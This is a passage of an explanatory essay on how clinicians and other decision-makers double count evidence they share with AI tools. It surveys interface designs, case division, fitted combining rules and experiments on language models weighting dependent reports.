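All three designs with a recommendation made people more willing to say yes. For someone with a sensitivity of 1 (an invented but typical-looking figure for the ability to tell real themes from false ones), the largest shift would raise hits from 25% to 37% and false alarms from 5% to 9%. Overall accuracy did not differ between the designs, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change.

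Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. That may be too harsh, because people without AI were so reluctant to say yes that a lower threshold could have been an improvement if missed themes mattered. The evidence-only design also isn't clearly different from the plain recommendation, since the gap between them is 0.10 and each figure has a standard error of 0.06. It took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the recommendation.

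A lower threshold doesn't measure double counting either. People who double count should become too sure of their answer when the AI agrees with it, whether that answer is yes or no. Detecting this would require looking separately at their confidence in cases where they and the AI agreed.

### Asking what the model would do

None of these designs has the clinician consider how surprising the model's flag is, given what they have already seen. Another design would have the clinician answer two questions before the output appears. Of ten patients with an X-ray like this one who have the disease, how many would the model flag? How many would it flag out of ten healthy patients with an X-ray like this one?

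If the clinician answers nine and five, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and a flag raises the probability to 11%. The same two answers give the ratio for a failure to flag.

The words "like this one" matter most in the question, because a clinician who quotes the manufacturer's 70% and 1% is answering about patients in general and gets 83% again. Even a poor guess helps if it answers the right question. A clinician who says the model would flag only two of the ten healthy patients gets 24%, and one who says eight gets 7%. Both are much closer to 11% than 83% is.

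Related experiments had mixed results. In the Bonn experiment, a hint to think about where the averages came from almost eliminated neglect. But people who judged the reports of two doctors noticed the dependence and barely adjusted for it, perhaps because it isn't obvious how to convert a rating of dependence into a probability of disease. Asking for the two frequencies avoids this problem because they go directly into the calculation.

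The bigger difficulty is that clinicians may have no idea what the answers are. To learn the number of healthy patients, which matters most, a clinician would have to see what the model does with misleading X-rays. A random sample of past cases contains few of these. A better set for training clinicians would consist largely of suspicious-looking X-rays from patients who turned out to be healthy, with the model's output for each.

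### What doctors think of the extra time

All these designs add work for busy people. Bach and colleagues studied this problem at a university hospital in Aalborg, Denmark, where ophthalmologists use software to help check diabetic patients' retinas. The software marks two kinds of small red lesion and labels each image green, yellow or red. The doctors normally look at ten images per patient. When every label was green, they spent about 5 seconds on each image instead of 15, saving well over a minute per patient.

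The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the labels until the doctor had entered an assessment. Doctors who had found something also had to justify it in writing. When only the software had found something, the prototype showed the doctor where.

Three of the six doctors doubted that their diagnoses could get any more accurate. The other three expected an improvement but also expected to work more slowly. Two doctors pointed out that they would have to examine every image afresh, without the overview the colours gave them, and one said this would be ideal if time were unlimited. The written justification was unpopular because it largely repeated what the doctors already put in the patient's record. Four thought the warning about a possible miss would be the most useful part, though several felt the software would be fact-checking them.

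Nobody measured whether the prototype improved accuracy or how long it took. The interviews show how much agreement reassured the doctors. One said that the green labels gave her "a feeling of security". But the software checks only for red lesions, and another doctor recalled a green label on an image with a large tumour.

When neither the doctor nor the software had found anything, the prototype displayed a banner saying so. Bach and colleagues added it because doctors had said they found it reassuring when the software agreed with them. The banner does no harm as a reminder that the software found no red lesions either. But the doctor and the software looked at the same photograph, and if it was blurred, both can miss a lesion.

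### An experiment that would test double counting directly

No published experiment appears to have tested whether making people reason forward from the data reduces double counting. Amin and colleagues describe the error as mistaking agreement for independent corroboration, so a direct test has to vary how independent the AI's reading is from the person's and see whether people respond to the difference.

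Suppose participants see ten cues about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. They get help from one of two equally accurate models, each of which also has ten cues. The first model shares one cue with the participant (an overlap of 0.1), and the second shares nine (0.9). Participants know how many cues each model shares with them. Kong and colleagues estimated awareness and trust separately by pairing the same workers with different AIs, and this experiment could do the same.

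If a participant's own cues justify 80%, their final answers should be:

| Model's output | Correct answer, overlap 0.1 | Correct answer, overlap 0.9 | Answer if the participant ignores overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 81% | 94% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 86% |

Participants who allow for the overlap give answers about 12 percentage points apart for the two models, while those who ignore it give the same answer for both. Distrust can't produce this gap, because a participant who ignores the overlap and gives the models half weight will say 89% in the top row with either model. The bottom row also tests whether participants adjust their estimates in the right direction. When the overlap is 0.9, a prediction of 60% should lower a participant's estimate, but a participant who ignores the overlap will raise it.

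Researchers would randomly assign participants to see the model's output alongside the cues or to use one of the four designs. Because the cues are invented, they can calculate what each participant should have believed before seeing the model, so they don't have to ask everyone for a first judgement. Asking for one would turn every group into a test of judging first. Another group would look at the cues a second time without any model, to measure the effect of a second look alone.

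A design works if it widens the gap between a participant's answers with the two models. If the argument about shared evidence is right, recording a judgement first should barely change the gap, while asking what the model would do should widen it most. The list of evidence may or may not widen it, depending on whether people cross off what they have already seen.

Success with invented cues would not guarantee success in a hospital, where nobody can count the shared cues. The next step would be to repeat the test with radiologists, using X-rays on which researchers had already compared the model with a radiologist. Among the patients the radiologist flagged, they would have measured how often the model also flagged those who were sick and how often it also flagged those who were healthy.

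## Changing what the model supplies and who combines the evidence

Interfaces that encourage forward reasoning still leave users to decide how much the model's output should change their judgment. Other remedies leave users with less of that decision, or none of it. A hospital can tell clinicians what data went into the model, use a model that reports only what clinicians tend to miss, divide the cases between the clinicians and the model, or have software combine their readings.

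### Showing what went into the model

People should give a model's estimate less weight when they know something important that the model doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own estimate with the model's using the same weights, whether or not they have valuable private information.

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 140 ice creams on each of two days, and an algorithm forecasts 100 for both. On the first day, the manager knows about a street festival that will add 40 sales. On the second, the manager has only a hunch based on the same sales records that the algorithm uses. Averaging the two figures gives 120 for both days. If the hunch is worthless, the right forecasts are 140 for the first day and 100 for the second.

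Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's remedy is to show people which inputs the algorithm uses. If the list includes past sales and weather but not local events, a manager can tell that the festival is private information. Such a list might also have stopped the demand planner from adjusting the forecast for a promotion it already included.

A list of inputs helps less when the person and the model use the same input. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew that their model used only the image, but they couldn't tell from this whether it had responded to the same shadow as they had.

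The model's reasoning might fill that gap, but showing it has a drawback. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. After studying ten past hiring decisions, they judged each of 40 candidates twice, before and after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the right answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI lacked this rating.

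| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra rating | Accuracy gained with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning led participants to give less weight to what only they knew. The last column may overstate this effect because it compares accuracy on the last 20 candidates with accuracy on the first 20. On the first 20, following the AI was a good idea and seeing its reasoning helped a little, so participants who saw it had less room to improve. The agreement figures are easier to interpret. Participants who saw the reasoning followed the AI about four points more often, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important rating.

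One possible explanation is that the reasoning repeated the education and experience ratings, and participants took this as a further argument for the AI's answer. That would be double counting, but participants gave only yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how their confidence changed. Nobody seems to have directly compared showing a list of inputs with showing an account of the reasoning. For now, the list seems safer to display, and it takes almost no effort to provide.

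### Supplying only what is new

Moehring suggested to Krass that developers could train AI tools to focus on information people aren't already using. The model's reading would then be conditionally independent of the person's by design, so the person would be right to count both in full. One way to train such a model would be to give it the clinician's reading and reward it only for improving on that reading.

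A model trained this way could look poor when tested alone. Suppose the person again has 20 cues. One model has 10 cues that are all new to the person, and another has 30, including all of the person's 20. An ideal reasoner would do equally well with either model, because both bring the total to 30 different cues. The table gives expected squared errors, ignoring prior beliefs and scaled so that the unaided person's error is 1.

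| Model | Model alone | Person with the model, ignoring overlap | Error the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cues, all new | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 30 cues, 20 of them shared | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The 10-cue model is the better assistant, although it is weaker on its own, and it leaves the person with the right amount of confidence. A hospital that compared the two models on a benchmark would probably buy the 30-cue model. But the 30-cue model alone does as well as a person working with the 10-cue model, so this favors the 10-cue model only where a person has to make the decision.

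McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also choose recommendations for their effect on people's decisions, and their framework includes the option of sending none. In an online experiment with a simulated hiring task, they showed how the framework could explain the performance of different recommendation algorithms. They also derived algorithms that limit the damage in the worst case and that developers can build with limited training data.

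Alternatively, a hospital can keep its existing model and have software remove what the clinician's reading already predicts. Suppose a clinician measures a tumour at 10 mm and an equally precise model measures it at 12 mm, and they share half their cues. In the cue framework, half of the model's figure comes from the clinician's own average, and the rest is new:

new part = (12 − 0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 14 mm

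The new part, 14 mm, should get a third of the weight of the clinician's measurement, so the combined estimate is 11 mm. A clinician who averaged 10 and 12 would also get 11 mm, but would be too sure of it. Clinicians might need time to get used to the display, because neither they nor the model produced the 14 mm figure.

For the rare-disease X-ray, the software could report that when this clinician has flagged a patient, a flag from the model multiplies the odds of disease by 1.8. To calculate that number, the hospital needs past cases with the clinician's unaided reading, the model's output and a confirmed diagnosis.

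The clinician wrongly flags about 1,000 in every 100,000 patients, so it takes about 10,000 X-rays to collect 100 false alarms. If the model also flagged 50 of those 100, its true rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%. Assuming the model flags 90% of the sick patients the clinician flagged, the probability of disease after both flags would then be between 9.5% and 14%, enough to rule out 83%. Checking the 90% is much harder, because collecting 100 such sick patients would take about 143,000 X-rays.

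Several hospitals could pool their cases, though an average over many clinicians may not fit any one clinician. The records also go out of date. Once every clinician sees the model's output, nobody produces unaided readings, so the hospital would have to withhold the output in a random share of cases to keep collecting them. If radiologists learn that the model is good at spotting broken ribs, they may look at the ribs less carefully, which changes how much their readings overlap with the model's.

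### Dividing the cases

Clinicians can't double count a model's output if they never see it. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to work out which cases should go to a radiologist alone, the model alone or a radiologist with the model's prediction. At each level of the model's prediction, they compared the cost of wrong decisions under the three options and added $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. They treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding.

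For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case alone if a missed finding costs less than $100. When a missed finding is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the model. The most accurate way of dividing the cases leads to fewer costly mistakes and saves $4.90 per patient compared with having unaided radiologists read everything.

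Assisted radiologists get few cases because they rarely outperform both the model alone and unassisted radiologists. When the model's prediction is close to zero, seeing it helps radiologists, but the model alone does better still. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with assistance.

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to assisted radiologists. The model would still decide 21% of cases alone when a missed finding costs $10,000, because in those cases the radiologist would only confirm its decision.

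The calculation treats each finding separately. If the model decides about a patient's heart and a radiologist decides about the lungs, the radiologist still has to open the image, and most of the saved time is lost. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test the division on new radiologists.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran such a test in fact-checking. In the first stage, they measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimated probability that a statement was true. People did worse than the AI when that probability was below 33% or above 69%. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest, about 45% of the total, along with the AI's probability. In the second stage, each participant judged statements under this policy and four others.

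| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of their statements that is true | 74.7% |
| AI alone (calculated) | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| People | A rough version of the AI's probability, with three levels | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
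| People | Only the share of all statements that is true | 68.9% |

The difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made no measurable difference. But if people have to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability adds about 3.5 percentage points.

The researchers used first-stage results to predict the accuracy of all five policies, and every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the second-stage estimate. Such predictions may not be as accurate in radiology, because the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption fails when the person's and the AI's readings overlap heavily. Suppose they always read a statement identically. If the AI puts a statement at 50%, the person is also unsure and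 will be right half the time. But if 50% is an average over statements that the AI puts at 0% or 100%, the person already knows the answer to each one. A hospital would therefore have to directly test each way of dividing its cases.

Dividing the cases doesn't remove the overlap completely either. Suppose 15% of all patients have a certain finding, but 30% of those the model is unsure about have it. A radiologist who gets only the uncertain cases will learn to start from 30%. If a faint shadow made the model unsure, that 30% already reflects the shadow. A radiologist who then sees the shadow and multiplies the odds by 4 counts it twice and reaches 63%, even without seeing the model's output.

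### Who answers for the model's decisions

The more obvious objection to dividing the cases is that somebody has to take responsibility when a model working alone misses a tumour on an X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician instead of deciding alone.

Sharing the liability can also lead to vaguer advice. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, analyses a provider who advises a human decision-maker when both bear the losses from mistakes. The human can pay for a closer review of a case. Because the advice affects whether the human does so, the provider may do best to make it vaguer, sometimes sending the same message for cases that call for opposite decisions. A clinician who receives a vague message will find it even harder to work out how much of it is new.

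Radiologists who see only difficult X-rays may also lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and they would be out of practice if the software failed. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

Any division of work between people and the model also has to change as the model changes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recalculated theirs for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. People would still get 13.9% of the statements, but their help would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Accuracy is becoming a weak reason to keep people in this task, where they have little private information. It is a stronger reason to keep a clinician who can examine the patient and learn things the model doesn't have.

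### Letting software combine the readings

Software can use both readings and still count the shared evidence only once. The clinician records a judgement before seeing the model's, and a program combines the two with a rule fitted to past cases. When both flag a patient, the program can simply look up the share of past patients flagged by both who turned out to be sick. In the partial-overlap example, that is 63 out of about 563, or 11%.

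For probabilities, the simplest rule is a weighted sum:

combined log-odds = a + u × (person's log-odds) + v × (model's log-odds)

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of a, u and v that best predict the truth in the past cases. Nobody has to estimate the overlap separately, because the fitted weights already reflect it. If the person and the model are equally capable, start from even odds and share half their cues, u and v will both be about 0.67, and two readings of 80% will combine to the correct 86%.

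In the chest X-ray data, a rule of this kind outperformed 86% of the radiologists, while the model alone outperformed 78%. In fact-checking, a more flexible rule classified 75.3% of statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the people whose answers it used. But dividing the statements between people and the AI did about as well, at 74.9%, and did not require collecting people's probabilities and feeding them into a formula.

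The rule works only while people report what they believe. Suppose a clinician is 80% sure and knows the software will give their log-odds half weight. The clinician can report 94% to make the 80% count in full. If many clinicians do this, the next version of the rule will give their readings even less weight, and they will have to exaggerate more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky left such systems out of their tests partly because of this risk. Paying people for the accuracy of their own reports would help, but hospitals don't normally pay clinicians that way.

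People may also stop trying if they think their reading hardly matters. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

In a hospital, the clinician is usually the one who has to act on the combined figure. Suppose the software returns 11%, and the clinician remembers the suspicious shadow and raises the figure to 20%. The 11% already reflects the shadow, so raising it for that reason undoes the correction. Forbidding any change would prevent this, but it would also exclude anything the clinician learned after recording the first judgement.

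*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that the algorithm doesn't use. The shop manager would answer "40 more" on the day of the festival and "no change" on the day of the hunch. The sales records then enter the forecast only through the algorithm. In simple mathematical models where people's judgements contain random error, this produces more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast.

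The narrower question suits people who have private information and know what the algorithm already uses. A demand planner who doesn't know that the forecast includes the promotion will still add its effect again. A radiologist who has only the X-ray has no private information to report. They can contribute only a second reading of the same image, which only a fitted rule can use properly.

### Can a language model do the combining?

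A fitted rule needs numbers, but much of the evidence in medicine and forecasting comes as text. Language models can read and combine this evidence, provided they don't double count it too.

Shao and colleagues tested several models on puzzles with exact answers. In each puzzle, two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no question, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave the starting probability and described exactly how each source's reports depended on one another, from fully independent to exact copies.

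Claude Opus 5.5 matched the correct probability almost perfectly in all but two of 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports and treated three exact copies as about 2.9 separate reports. GPT-6 Luna, another small model, made the opposite mistake and barely moved from the starting probability.

The researchers then told the models to use only the first report from each source. The table shows how this changed their error, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability.

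| Model | When reports were independent | When reports were exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Rose by 0.044 | No change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rose by 0.030 | Fell by 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Fell by 0.014 | No clear change |

The two strongest models followed the instruction exactly and got worse, because it made them discard good evidence. Luna mostly failed to follow it but improved anyway, because the instruction prompted it to move further from the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether a model obeyed would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases. A gentler note, which warned against counting too much or too little, did almost no harm to any of the four models but usually helped little.

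In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, the prompt described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had previously matched it in all 998. The words didn't contain enough information to work out the exact answer, so the lower scores are hardly a failure. For the strongest models, the main obstacle is finding out how much the sources overlap rather than doing the calculation.

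Real documents rarely come with that information, and their layout can mislead a model. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models passages for and against various claims. When the same 160 words from one document appeared as four records instead of one, the models' preference for the side those words supported rose by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four different sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

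Part of this came from the extra headings and labels. When Liu and colleagues held those and the length constant, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and some were not statistically significant. In a test with invented products, splitting up material from a single marketing brief made three models favour the product more but one favour it less. The order of the passages also had a large effect. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, but a system that splits documents before a model reads them could still accidentally change the answer.

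Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records by source before the model sees them, so that each source counts once but keeps all its different facts. Someone first has to know which records come from the same source, and the text may not reveal it. If two notes in a patient's file contain the same sentence, two doctors may have made the same observation, or one may have copied the other, and software can't tell which happened from the words alone.

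When there is a record of where each claim came from, a model can be trained to use it. Huang and colleagues trained two small models on sets of invented reports, labelled to show which ones merely passed on earlier reports. The training penalised a model for changing its answer after a repeated report, and required a new observation to have the same effect no matter how many repetitions came before it.

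Compared with ordinary training on the correct probabilities, this training reduced errors in the response to new evidence by 41% to 44% and drift after eight repetitions by 89% to 91%. A model that ignored everything would also drift less, so the researchers checked whether the two models responded differently to a new observation than to a copy. On a scale where 1 is the correct difference in response, the models scored 0.03 and 0.07 after ordinary training and 0.78 and 0.77 after the new training.

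A record of sources could help when a claim passes back and forth between people and chatbots. It would help less when a clinician and a model read the same X-ray, because it would show only that both readings came from one image, which the clinician already knows. To learn how often the same shadow misleads them both, the hospital would have to count the false alarms they share.
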